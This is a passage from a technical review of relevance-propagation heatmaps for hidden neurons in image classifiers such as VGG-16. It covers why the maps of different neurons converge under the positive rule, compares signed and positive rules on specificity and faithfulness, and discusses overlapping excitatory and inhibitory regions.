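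Gu and colleagues acknowledged that their method still gave similar maps for similar classes, and that the maps for some classes did not make sense. The method would therefore be of limited help in distinguishing two breeds of dog.

### Later work on hidden neurons

No independent repeat of the eight-neuron test has turned up. Gu (2023) presents the class-level result on VGG-16 again in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, but that result comes from the same work. Other follow-up has mostly concerned output classes. *CASE* (2025), for instance, tests statistically whether explanation methods systematically fail to distinguish a network's two highest-scoring classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-examined a different contrastive method and disputed the claim that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones.

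Researchers have continued to make maps for hidden neurons. *Harnessing spatial homogeneity of neuroimaging data* (2020) starts LRP from hidden neurons to find the relevance of one filter in a network that processes brain scans. It uses the alpha-beta rule, which Gu and colleagues did not test, so their result may not apply to these maps. The genomics paper *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) computes maps for groups of hidden units, but calls them descriptive and claims no control over their error rate.

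Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) rely more heavily on such maps in their study of game-playing agents, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They select the neurons in an agent's last hidden layer that carry at least 90% of the relevance and compute a map for each. They then add up the relevance that falls on each object on the screen, such as the ball or the paddle, weighting each neuron by its own relevance. They use separate neurons on the premise, taken from earlier work, that neurons in this layer capture different concepts. The total would not reveal if this premise were false, because it would still give a plausible figure for the ball and the paddle even if all the maps were near copies of one another.

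Bhati, Neha and colleagues (2024) write in *Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that existing LRP methods "often struggle with precision in evaluating individual neuron contributions". They propose a method for selecting neurons in VGG-16 that combines activations from the forward pass with relevance from the backward pass, draws the network as a graph, and keeps a small number of paths through the most important neurons. Heatmaps then show the image regions that belong to those paths.

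The paper gives two opposite rules for selecting neurons. For each neuron, the algorithm takes the difference between the forward and backward results and compares it with a threshold one standard deviation below the mean. According to the text, neurons above the threshold stay and the rest become zero, but the printed algorithm sets the values above the threshold to zero. If the values followed a bell curve, the first rule would keep about 84% of the neurons and the second about 16%.

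Bhati and colleagues propose deciding how many paths to keep by comparing predicted values with actual ones, using mean squared error and a percentage error, but the paper gives no scores for either. Even a low error would show only that the chosen paths were enough to reproduce the prediction, not that a neuron's map was specific to that neuron.

In the main example, an imagined researcher examines one photograph of a castle. The relevance heatmap for five paths highlights towers, walls and windows, and the activation heatmap covers broader regions. To picture a single neuron, the method sets all other activations to zero and runs deconvolution, reusing the stored positions of the maximum values from pooling. Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that a similar procedure produces pictures that change very little from one neuron to another. Bhati and colleagues do not compare the pictures of two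 neurons on the same photograph or remove any part of the castle to see which neurons respond. They leave user studies to future work.

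## Why the maps of different neurons converge

In the toyshop photograph, covering one small patch usually lowered one neuron's activation more than the others', so the neurons probably don't all depend on the same pixels. Yet their maps are nearly identical, so something in the backward calculation must erase the differences between neurons. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the record of the forward pass. A later, better-supported explanation is the positive rule's repeated averaging.

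### Shared masks

The mask argument starts with inactive neurons, which output zero and so contribute nothing to the layer above. They receive no relevance under any rule that divides relevance in proportion to contributions. In a max-pooling window, only the position with the largest value receives relevance. The forward pass determines which neurons are active and which positions have the largest values before the analyst chooses a neuron to explain, so the same neurons in each layer and the same pixels are eligible for relevance whichever neuron is chosen. Gu and colleagues concluded that the map shows this pattern of eligible pixels, and that the pattern can't depend on the neuron being explained.

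Deep Taylor decomposition keeps only the first-order term of each expansion, but this approximation cannot be what makes the maps converge. Under the method's assumptions, the same propagation rules provably follow even when all the higher-order terms are included.

The mask argument's premises are sound, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because eligible pixels can still receive very different scores. In the two-pixel network, n computes 2h₁ − h₂, and another neuron could compute 2h₂ − h₁. Both hidden neurons are active, so the record is the same for both calculations. Yet the signed rule gives the maps (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the positive rule gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). Gu and colleagues conceded that the values might differ slightly between classes. The argument depends on the differences being slight, but the masks don't explain why they would be.

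The gradient uses the same masks and pooling choices as LRP, so if these were enough to make maps alike, gradient maps should be as alike as LRP maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found by eye that gradient maps barely changed from neuron to neuron, so shared masks may account for some of the resemblance. But measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 show that the gradient retains much more information about its starting point than the positive rule does. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, therefore rejected the mask explanation and proposed another.

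### Repeated averaging

Their explanation concerns the sizes of the shares that neurons pass down. Imagine a network in which every layer has two active neurons, A and B. Under the positive rule, A sends 0.8 of its relevance to the A below it and 0.2 to the B below it. B sends 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. An analyst runs the calculation twice, once from A and once from B, with one unit of relevance each time:

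| Layers passed | Relevance of (A, B), starting from A | Relevance of (A, B), starting from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.72, 0.28) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.752, 0.248) | (0.744, 0.256) | 0.008 |

The gap shrinks fivefold per layer because the shares that A and B send to the lower A differ by only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Both columns approach (0.75, 0.25), which another step would leave unchanged. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, and after that many layers the gap would be less than a billionth.

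This result depends on the shares, even if every neuron stays eligible. If A sent (0.9, 0.1) and B sent (0.1, 0.9), the gap would shrink by only a fifth per layer, and about 5% of it would remain after thirteen layers. If A sent everything to the lower A and B sent everything to the lower B, the gap would never shrink.

Sixt and colleagues write each step of the positive rule as a multiplication by a matrix:

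Rₗ = Zₗ⁺ · Rₗ₊₁

The vector Rₗ lists the relevance of every neuron in layer l. Each column of the matrix Zₗ⁺ lists the nonnegative shares of relevance that one neuron in layer l + 1 passes down to the neurons in layer l. A calculation that runs from layer k down to the pixels, which are layer 0, therefore multiplies its starting vector by the product Z₀⁺ · Z₁⁺ · … · Zₖ₋₁⁺.

Their theorem concerns an endless sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, with sizes that stay bounded and entries that settle towards a limit. It excludes two cases: a limit with a column of zeros, and a limit in which two columns are orthogonal, which for non-negative columns means that two neurons send relevance to entirely different places. In all other cases the product converges to a matrix of rank one:

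A₁ · A₂ · A₃ · … = c · γᵀ

Here c is a single column of numbers and γᵀ is a single row. Multiplying this matrix by any starting vector v gives (γᵀv) · c, which is c times a number. The starting vector can change the size of the result and possibly its sign, but the direction is always c. Since heatmaps are normally rescaled for display, two neurons with different starting vectors get the same picture.

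Geometrically, the columns of A₁ are vectors that lie in a cone. Every column of A₁A₂ is a combination of those vectors with no negative weights, so it lies inside the same cone, and each further matrix narrows the cone until only one direction is left. The first matrix is the one nearest the pixels, so the layers closest to the image largely fix this direction, and later layers have less and less influence. Sixt and colleagues accordingly describe the resulting maps as highlighting low-level features. The shares also depend on the activations, so c changes from photograph to photograph, which would explain why the maps in the earlier experiments looked informative.

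A real network has a fixed number of layers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the columns will be close after thirteen layers or any other specific number. To estimate how fast they converge, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The columns of the non-negative matrices approached each other exponentially fast and were the same to within rounding error after seven multiplications. However, the simulation treated each 3 × 3 convolution as if it covered a single position, so it left out the mixing of neighboring positions, which matters for maps.

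A convolutional neuron sends relevance only to a small window in the layer below it. Two neurons on opposite sides of a photograph start with windows that don't overlap, so their relevance can't mix until the windows grow wide enough to overlap. Sixt and colleagues note that with 1 × 1 convolutions the windows never overlap, and convergence happens separately at each position. With larger windows, convergence spreads across the image, but more slowly than in a fully connected layer.

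This suggests that a single neuron's map can preserve the neuron's position while losing what distinguishes it from its neighbours in other channels. The 512 neurons at one position in VGG-16's last convolutional layer are the most vulnerable to this loss because they share a receptive field and have many layers beneath them. Neurons near the input should keep more distinct maps because their relevance passes through fewer matrices. Mahendran and Vedaldi's maps, though made with other methods, were also most alike in the deeper layer.

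### Which rules converge

The theorem covers every method that uses the positive rule throughout the network, including deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. It doesn't cover the signed rule, whose shares can be negative. If A sent (2, −1) and B sent (−1, 2), conservation would still hold, but starting from A would give (14, −13) after three layers, and starting from B would give (−13, 14). The gap between the maps triples at every layer, which makes them easy to tell apart, but the scores in each map become large numbers that nearly cancel.

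Negative shares don't always prevent convergence. With (1.1, −0.1) from A and (0.9, 0.1) from B, the gap shrinks fivefold per layer, exactly as in the first example. The alpha-beta rule can therefore converge or not, so Sixt and colleagues measured whether it does. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 converged on their networks. The setting α = 5, β = 4 converged less on VGG-16, where its maps were also noisier, but still considerably on ResNet-50. The brain-scan study that made maps for hidden neurons with the alpha-beta rule could have the same problem, to a degree that would depend on the settings and the depth of the network.

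They measured convergence by replacing the relevance in a late layer with two lists of random numbers, running both backward, and computing the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when one list of relevance values is a positive multiple of the other. Sixt and colleagues propagated five random lists per image backward through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, using 200 images, and measured how similar the results became. In convolutional layers they compared the lists position by position, so the test measured convergence among channels at the same position. Every backpropagation method they tested except the signed rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. With the positive rule, even the six-layer network had a median similarity above 0.999999.

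Tests with random starting values give more useful evidence about hidden neurons than comparisons of class maps do, because the random values can represent any mixture of neurons in the layer. Choosing a single neuron means starting with a list that has one non-zero entry. Such a list is unlike a typical random draw, but if the product of matrices is close to rank one, it also ends up in the common direction.

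A second test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The scores were very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

DeepLIFT gives the best evidence about the mechanism. It explains the difference between an activation and its value on a reference image, such as a blurred copy, and it tracks positive and negative contributions separately. During the backward pass, a negative weight can turn a positive contribution into a negative one, or the reverse. When Sixt and colleagues disabled this exchange, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. The theory had predicted this, because positive and negative contributions then each pass through a chain of matrices whose entries all have one sign.

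The explanation is less complete for some other methods. PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimate of the signal in the data, converged in the measurements, but Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution discard negative signals during the backward pass, so no fixed matrix describes each step and the theorem doesn't apply. The gradient, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image) and methods that only alter the input avoid this problem, though they may have others.

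### What subtraction recovers

Contrastive LRP works by subtracting one map from another, and the example with A and B shows why this can help. After three layers the difference between the maps is

(0.752, 0.248) − (0.744, 0.256) = (0.008, −0.008)

Each map is the sum of the common direction and a small remainder. Because both maps have the same total, subtracting one from the other cancels the common part and leaves only the difference between the remainders. Setting the negative value to zero gives (0.008, 0), and after rescaling for display, the heatmap shows A at full brightness. A is the correct input to highlight, since the first calculation started from it.

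The remaining difference also keeps shrinking. Most of these calculations use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so a difference of a billionth would be lost to rounding before the subtraction. Sixt and colleagues therefore think contrastive LRP displays the remaining difference without resolving the underlying convergence. They make a similar objection to contrastive excitation backpropagation, which introduces negative shares only in the last fully connected layer. This makes the maps more specific to a class, but they expect that a network with more fully connected layers would lose the difference again.

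In the toyshop test, some usable difference survived in VGG-16, because most of the contrastive maps picked out the patches that mattered most to their own neurons. This may be because convergence spreads slowly across positions. The lion, the panda and the bird were in different places, so even a faint remainder could point to the right one. Two neurons that respond to different features of the same toy would be much harder to separate. The remainders may also resemble each other, because in a larger network some differences shrink more slowly than others and come to dominate what is left. This could be why Gu and colleagues found many neurons with the same contrastive map, though they didn't test this explanation.

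### A trade-off between specificity and faithfulness

If negative shares prevent convergence, the obvious remedy is to use the signed rule. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured what that costs on VGG-16. Their paper derives the usual LRP rules from a single optimisation problem, in which choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference flow for relevance to follow. The derivation doesn't favour one rule over another, so they compared the rules by experiment:

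| Rule | Similarity of the top two classes' maps | Faithfulness | Share of relevance on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.76 | 0.053 | 0.736 |
| Positive | 1.00 | 0.431 | 0.816 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.00 | 0.431 | 0.855 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | 0.577 |

The alpha-beta rule here is a version that conserves relevance even at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign.

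For the first column, Gibaru and Nyiri made two maps for each of 50 photographs, one for the class that VGG-16 ranked highest and one for the class it ranked second. They ranked each map's pixels by relevance, ignoring the signs, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same. The positive rule's 1.00 is rounded, and ranks ignore size, so the maps could still differ by the kind of small remainder that subtraction picks up. A high correlation also may not show a fault in the rule, because the two highest-ranked classes often look alike, and a good method might give them similar maps. Sixt and colleagues' test avoids this problem by using a randomly chosen class. Still, similarity between the classes can't be the whole explanation, because the signed rule scored 0.76 on the same pairs.

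Even 0.76 is high for maps that are supposed to explain different neurons. Part of the similarity probably comes from the pixels, because the signed rule in VGG-16 multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which is the same for both classes. The masks may also contribute.

To calculate the faithfulness score, Gibaru and Nyiri divided each of 200 photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and added up the relevance in each patch. They blurred the patches one after another, from most to least relevant, and tracked the network's output for the predicted class. Then they repeated this from least to most relevant. With a good map, the output should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two output curves.

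The signed rule is barely better than a random map by this measure. Its scores alternate between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, so adding up the 256 pixels in a patch largely cancels them. Much of the poor result may therefore come from the coarse patches, and the individual pixel scores may be more accurate than their sums. The signed rule also assigned an average of 92% of the class score to the biases and 8% to the pixels, whereas the positive rule assigned 16% to the biases.

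A map can get a high faithfulness score without being specific to a class, and Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their measure gives higher scores to maps that cover the object. The positive rule can therefore locate the important part of a photograph well and still rank the pixels the same way for two different classes.

Another result counts against the mask explanation. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise far too faint to see to 40 photographs. In the median photograph, it changed 176 of the network's 13.6 million active-or-inactive states and the winners of 2,785 pooling windows. The signed map changed by 1.5%, and the positive map by only 0.06%. The signed rule is thus more sensitive to changes in this record of states and winners, and its maps also differ more between classes. If the record made maps alike, the more sensitive rule would more naturally produce the more similar maps.

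All of these measurements start from output neurons. Maps for hidden neurons might behave similarly, because their relevance passes through the same lower layers, but Gibaru and Nyiri did not compare maps from two hidden neurons.

They also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022 whose hidden neurons can have negative values. On this network, the positive rule lost 45% of the class score in the median photograph, because some neurons received only negative contributions and the rule could not pass their relevance back. A repaired version, which divides the relevance of such neurons among their negative contributions, conserved the score and reached a faithfulness of 0.216. The signed rule, which is no longer the same as gradient times input on this network, also reached 0.216. The highest faithfulness was 0.249, for a rule that adjusts α and β at each neuron according to the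 neuron's activity.

So the signed rule's large disadvantage on VGG-16 doesn't hold for every network. But the ConvNeXt scores measure faithfulness and don't show whether the maps of different neurons converge in that network. The repaired rule has no negative shares, so the averaging argument could still apply to it. None of the experiments described here used transformers, the architecture behind most current large models, so the results may not apply to that architecture.

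### Different rules for different layers

Developers of LRP have acknowledged that using a single rule throughout a deep network works badly. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the alpha-beta rule tends to assign relevance to similar input features whichever class the calculation starts from. With the signed rule, gradients in deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that the maps become hard to read.

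One recommendation is to combine the rules, much as Samek and colleagues did, using the signed or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The input layer often uses a flat rule, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs, regardless of weights or activations. Extending the flat rule to more layers makes the map coarser.

On a photograph with a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, uniform rules highlighted much the same areas of VGG-16's input for both classes. The combination gave each animal its own map and marked contradictory evidence in a different colour. To test this on a larger scale, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of a map's positive relevance falls inside a box around the labelled object:

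μ = R_in / R_tot  and  μ_w = μ · S_tot / S_in

R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are the corresponding areas. If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds half the relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. The study used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with VGG-16 and about 10,000 PASCAL VOC images with another network. It reported that combining rules improved localisation and the ability to distinguish classes.

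The measure assumes that the networks rely on the object rather than its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering one or the other, and covering the object lowered the class score more. But each ImageNet photograph has only one labelled class, so the measure has the same weakness there as the pointing game. The PASCAL VOC photographs are a better test because many contain several classes, and the comparison evaluates each class separately.

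Sixt and colleagues also found that combined rules only partly prevent convergence on VGG-16. Relevance doesn't converge in the fully connected layers, but it starts to once it enters the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers can change how bright each area of the map is, but not which details stand out within it. On ResNet-50, which averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, the combined rules did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

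That is enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, but of limited use for the supposed collar neuron. Suppose that neuron and a fur neuron sit at the same position of a late convolutional layer. Relevance from both passes down through convolutional layers only, so both maps should highlight the same details of the dog's neck. Starting from a neuron in VGG-16's first fully connected layer would help a little more, because one signed step could shift relevance from one area to another before the averaging began.

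### The dispute over randomised weights

Much of the wider argument about LRP concerns a different test, in which researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones and check whether its maps change. Adebayo and colleagues, who popularised the test, reported a failure only for guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues repeated it on VGG-16, randomising from the last layer towards the first, and found that the other converging methods also failed, because their maps stayed similar even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. For the positive rule, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but left the pattern intact, as expected if the later layers can only multiply a fixed direction by a number. By 2026, Sarpong and Commey had listed this failure in their taxonomy as the typical weakness of backpropagation with modified rules.

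Binder and colleagues questioned in 2023 what the test measures, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) summarises their objection. Randomising from the top down probably preserves the scale of the activations, so neurons with large activations still contribute strongly, and a map may keep its shape for that reason. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that the test ranks methods differently from tests that cover parts of the image. A method can therefore fail one and do well on the other, much as the positive rule gives poor specificity but good faithfulness on VGG-16.

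To explain why the maps survive, Zheng and colleagues show that guided backpropagation and the positive rule both discard terms that would pull the backward signal away from the activations. They argue that the signal therefore comes to resemble the image, and they measure this resemblance by the cosine similarity between the map and the input. They prove that the map approximates the input for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and very many neurons.

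A small example shows how random weights can reproduce an image. A two-pixel image can be drawn as an arrow, and the weights of eight hidden neurons as arrows spaced evenly around a circle. ReLU zeroes the outputs of the four neurons whose arrows point away from the image. If the backward signal gives the other four equal positive weight, their arrows add up to one that points roughly towards the image. The match gets closer with more neurons, even though the weights are untrained.

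Zheng and colleagues present this explanation as a replacement for earlier theories and report that its predictions fit their experiments better. For the positive rule, it may also complement Sixt and colleagues' theorem, which shows that the maps approach a single direction but doesn't specify which. If that direction is close to the image, the maps should look sharp and recognisable whichever neuron they start from. But Zheng and colleagues' proof concerns untrained networks with one hidden layer, so it is weaker evidence about a trained VGG-16 than direct measurements.

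Binder and colleagues' objection does not affect the evidence on specificity, because using random starting values or a randomly chosen class changes only where the calculation starts. The trained weights and the activations stay the same.

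## When the regions that raise and lower a neuron overlap

Even a relevance map for a single neuron can be hard to read, because the same part of a photograph may both raise and lower the neuron's activation. Analysts sometimes describe this as an overlap between the neuron's "maximally activating" and "minimally activating" regions, which can mean three different things.

The most direct comparison is between the pixels in a single photograph that raise one neuron's value and those that lower it. If the photograph shows a dog and the dog's neck does both, the neuron receives opposing evidence from the same place.

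An analyst might instead take the photographs on which the neuron's value is highest and lowest, and make a map for each. The maps come from different photographs, so their regions can match only in where they sit in the frame or in what they show. A shared position means little, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

We can also compare the maps of a strongly active neuron and a weakly active one for the same photograph. If both maps highlight the same region, they fail the specificity test in the same way as the toyshop maps. The overlap isn't evidence that the weakly active neuron is being suppressed. A neuron can have an activation of 0.1 because almost nothing in the photograph affects it, or because contributions of 50 and −49.9 nearly cancel.

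### The lowest value before and after ReLU

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative, so a large number of images usually tie for its lowest activation. If 6,000 of 10,000 photographs tie at zero, a program that returns the ten "minimally activating" ones chooses them arbitrarily, for example by file order.

In the two-pixel network, the neuron ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂) outputs 0 on both the image (1, 1) and a black image, but the sum before ReLU distinguishes them. The sum is −3 on (1, 1) and 0 on the black image, so only (1, 1) contains evidence against the neuron.

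In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) used values before ReLU to find the images that produce a neuron's lowest values, but doubted that these images matter much to how the network works. ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into 0, so making a negative sum more negative has no effect on later layers. They argued that negative weights stop a neuron from responding to images that would otherwise excite it. A banana neuron, for example, might need negative weights to avoid responding to a duck's bill.

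The lowest images were also hard to interpret. In the first convolutional layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), they looked roughly like the highest images with the colours reversed, such as black above orange where the highest image had orange above black. In late layers, the highest and lowest images seemed unrelated, and people in a test were worse at picking out the lowest image than they were for the first layer.

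Neurons in the brain can differ in this respect. According to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), many neurons in the visual cortex fire at a raised baseline rate, which some features increase and others reduce. The study ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through a computer model of each monkey neuron and collected those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. It first equalised the photographs' contrast within the neuron's receptive field, so that low contrast alone could not rank a photograph last.

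When such a neuron drops below the baseline, the signal it passes on changes, so the images on which its activation is lowest are informative. The same would be true of a ReLU neuron that is active on nearly every photograph. For a neuron that is usually at zero, it is more useful to ask what holds it down when something else in the photograph excites it.

### How one region comes to do both

A signed map gives each pixel one score, so the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels can't overlap with the lowest-scoring tenth, whatever the neuron. Overlap appears only when the analyst pools pixels into larger regions or splits each pixel's score into parts.

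Pooling alone can produce a great deal of overlap. In the signed rule's maps for VGG-16, where the sign alternates from pixel to pixel, Gibaru and Nyiri found that half of the relevance was negative on average. If the top tenth of the pixels were scattered at random, the chance that a given patch of 16 × 16 pixels contained none of them would be 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. The same is true of the bottom tenth. Almost every patch would then contain both kinds of pixel, so pooling would raise the overlap from zero to nearly total without any change in the network or the map.

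Positive and negative scores can cancel even within a single pixel, because a colour photograph has three values per pixel and a heatmap usually adds up their scores. If the red value scores 5, the blue value scores -5 and the green value scores 0, the total is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant.

The other source of overlap is the routes through the network. In the two-pixel network, each pixel can affect n = 2h₁ − h₂ through either hidden neuron, and the routes contribute as follows:

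| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive paths, through h₁ | 4 | 2 |
| Negative paths, through h₂ | −1 | −2 |
| Net (signed map) | 3 | 0 |
| Positive rule | 2 | 1 |

The positive and negative paths each reach both pixels, so the regions that raise and lower the neuron overlap completely. Neither the signed map nor the positive map shows this overlap.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, define the contribution of a path for feedforward networks in general. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, and let α run from 0 to 1 on the way. The contribution of the path from x₁ through h₁ to n is

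C = ∫₀¹ (∂n/∂h₁) · (∂h₁/∂x₁) · (dx₁/dα) dα

The integral matters when neurons switch on or off along the line. None do in the two-pixel network, so the integral equals the product 2 · 2 · 1 = 4. Summing all the paths from one pixel gives that pixel's Integrated Gradients score, which is 3 for one pixel and 0 for the other. Summing the paths through one hidden neuron gives 6 for h₁ and −3 for h₂, and summing all the paths gives the total change in n, 3. The totals agree at every level, but more of the opposing contributions cancel at each coarser level.

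Liu and colleagues looked for such cancellation in a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to read handwritten digits. They picked a neuron in the first hidden layer that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". This neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each score. It had a large net effect on the scores for "8" and "9". Its paths to the score for "3" were similar in strength to its paths to those scores, but the positive and negative ones happened to cancel.

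The example shows that a net score near zero can come from strong paths with opposite effects, but not how often this happens, because the selection criteria favoured a neuron whose activation was a poor guide to its contribution. The example also concerns the paths from a neuron to the output, while a relevance map concerns the paths from the pixels to the neuron.

Their second example, a three-layer convolutional model of the mouse retina, is closer to that case. The model was fitted to recordings from ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Each of its two hidden layers has 16 channels, so 256 paths, each passing through one channel per layer, connect the image to a cell. For the cell they examined, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones, and they became active just as excitation peaked. However,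 Liu and colleagues added up the contributions over all positions, so this is evidence that excitation and inhibition oppose each other within a channel, but it doesn't show that they come from overlapping image regions.

Listing every path is impossible in a deep network. A network with twelve layers of 128 neurons and an input of 784 pixels has about 10²⁸ paths. Liu and colleagues find the strongest ones with a search that calculates how strong any continuation of a partial path could be and always extends the most promising partial path. With the signed rule, an analyst who needs only the raising and lowering totals for one image can skip the search and pass two totals backward from each neuron, swapping them at every negative weight.

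In a deep network, the raising and lowering totals may produce nearly the same map for any neuron. A patch's combined size is the sum of the two totals, while its net score is the raising total minus the lowering total, in which a lot cancels. For example, a patch with a combined size of 1,000 and a net score of 10 has a raising total of 505 and a lowering total of 495. If most patches are like this, the two maps will be nearly identical.

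The combined size is also multiplied only by non-negative numbers as it passes backward, which was the main condition under which Sixt and colleagues proved that maps converge. A neuron's raising and lowering maps could therefore resemble other neurons' maps as well as each other. This follows from the arithmetic under certain conditions, and it needs testing on a real image classifier.

The split into positive and negative paths also depends on how a network computes its output. For pixels that aren't negative, n equals 3x₁, and a network with a single weight of 3 would compute the same function with no negative path. Two networks that respond identically to every image can therefore differ in whether their positive and negative paths overlap.

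### Neurons with opposed features

Hamblin and colleagues studied opposition in a neuron whose preferred feature was already fairly clear, a curve detector in InceptionV1. For each image, they multiplied every activation in the preceding layer by the gradient of the neuron's value before ReLU. In a ReLU network this gives the same scores as the signed rule, apart from the treatment of biases. They then added up the positive and negative products separately:

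E⁺ = Σ max(Sᵢ, 0)  and  E⁻ = Σ max(−Sᵢ, 0)

Here Sᵢ is the product for activation i. For the scores to count as a division of the neuron's value, E⁺ − E⁻ should be close to that value. Hamblin and colleagues tested this with 20 class scores in several networks. The match was nearly perfect through most layers but much worse at the pixels. They therefore stopped one layer short of the pixels and stretched that layer's grid over the image, so their regions are patches rather than exact sets of pixels.

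Images with a high E⁺ and a low E⁻ showed curves in the orientation that the neuron prefers. Images with a low E⁺ and a high E⁻ showed curves in the opposing orientation, and plain patches of colour scored low on both. A program that compared these heatmaps by content might well label both the neuron's highest and lowest images "a curve in the middle", which would be correct but would miss the orientation that separates them.

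Hamblin and colleagues were most interested in images that scored high on both sums, which they call maximally tense images. In some of them, an exciting curve and an inhibiting curve were in different places, and a two-colour heatmap could show which was which. In others, the excitation and the inhibition came from different channels at the same position, so a heatmap marks the same patch as the explanation for both.

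When these regions overlap, location can't identify the feature, because the same patch contains something that raises the neuron's activation and something that lowers it. The neuron may still have a feature. The curve detector consistently prefers a particular orientation, and inhibition from other curves helps make it selective.

To find out what the opposed features were, Hamblin and colleagues started with tense images on which the neuron's value was slightly below zero, so that excitation and inhibition nearly balanced. From each one, a program generated one image that strengthened only the positive contributions and another that strengthened only the negative ones. As a check, they did this for 20 random neurons across several layers, and the generated images raised and lowered the neurons' values as intended. These images help show what the features are as well as where they are,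 although someone still has to decide what the images depict.

A feature's position can also determine whether it excites or inhibits a neuron. Liu and colleagues cite a car detector in the same network. Wheels excite it when they are at the bottom and inhibit it when they are at the top, and windows do the opposite. A map could therefore be right to mark a wheel as positive in one photograph and negative in another, so it would be wrong to label the detector a "wheel neuron".

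The pixels that raise a neuron can also lie beside those that lower it. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) describes a convolutional network with paired channels whose effective weights are opposites. At an object's edge, one channel tends to respond on one side, or to one direction of brightness change, and its partner responds to the reverse. If a later neuron added the first channel and subtracted the second, the pixels that raise it would run alongside those that lower it, and slight blurring would merge them. These pairs are part of the network's design, so ordinary classifiers may have fewer of them.

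### Raising and lowering depend on the output

Shu's preprint *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) examined opposition between whole groups of channels. In earlier work on image classifiers, Shu had found that the channels with positive weights to a class score and those with negative weights both retained much of the scene, including the background, but their signed combination was concentrated on the foreground object. Two groups can therefore retain largely the same regions and have opposite effects on the output.

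The preprint tests this by editing the background texture of photographs and measuring how much each channel contributes to the resulting change in the output. It summarises the contributions t₁, t₂ and so on by the ratio

R = (Σ tᵢ)² / Σ tᵢ²

A ratio above 1 means that the contributions reinforce one another overall, and a ratio below 1 means that they partly cancel. The ratio depends on how the contributions are grouped. Suppose five channels contribute 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1. Their sum is 7 and the sum of their squares is 29, so R is 49/29, or about 1.7. Grouping them by sign gives two contributions, 9 and −2, and R falls to 49/85, or about 0.6. In 248 of 444 pet photographs, Shu found a ratio above 1 for the 512 single channels and below 1 for the two groups.

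The effects of changes to a network's internal values can also cancel when the changes are random. In the transformer ViT-B/16, the effects of texture edits cancelled strongly, but so did those of random changes, and Shu could not detect a difference between them. In another transformer, Swin-T, the effects of texture edits reinforced one another slightly, with a ratio of 1.113. Cancellation is therefore not universal, and without a comparison to random changes, it is not evidence that a network has learned to suppress a feature.

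Shu also showed that a group of units can have opposite roles for two outputs. Shu weakened the response of a fixed group of 384 units in ViT-B/16 and measured the gap between two class scores, for two different pairs of classes. Weakening the group increased the average effect of a background edit on one gap and reduced it on the other, and a second group showed the opposite pattern. All the changes were below a thousandth of a unit of score, so their practical importance is doubtful, but they illustrate why an analyst can't label a channel or region "inhibitory" without naming the neuron it inhibits.

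### Opposition that comes from interference

A tense image may be unrelated to the neuron's feature. Hamblin and colleagues attribute this problem to superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. An unrelated feature may then excite a neuron by accident, and the network needs negative weights to cancel that excitation.

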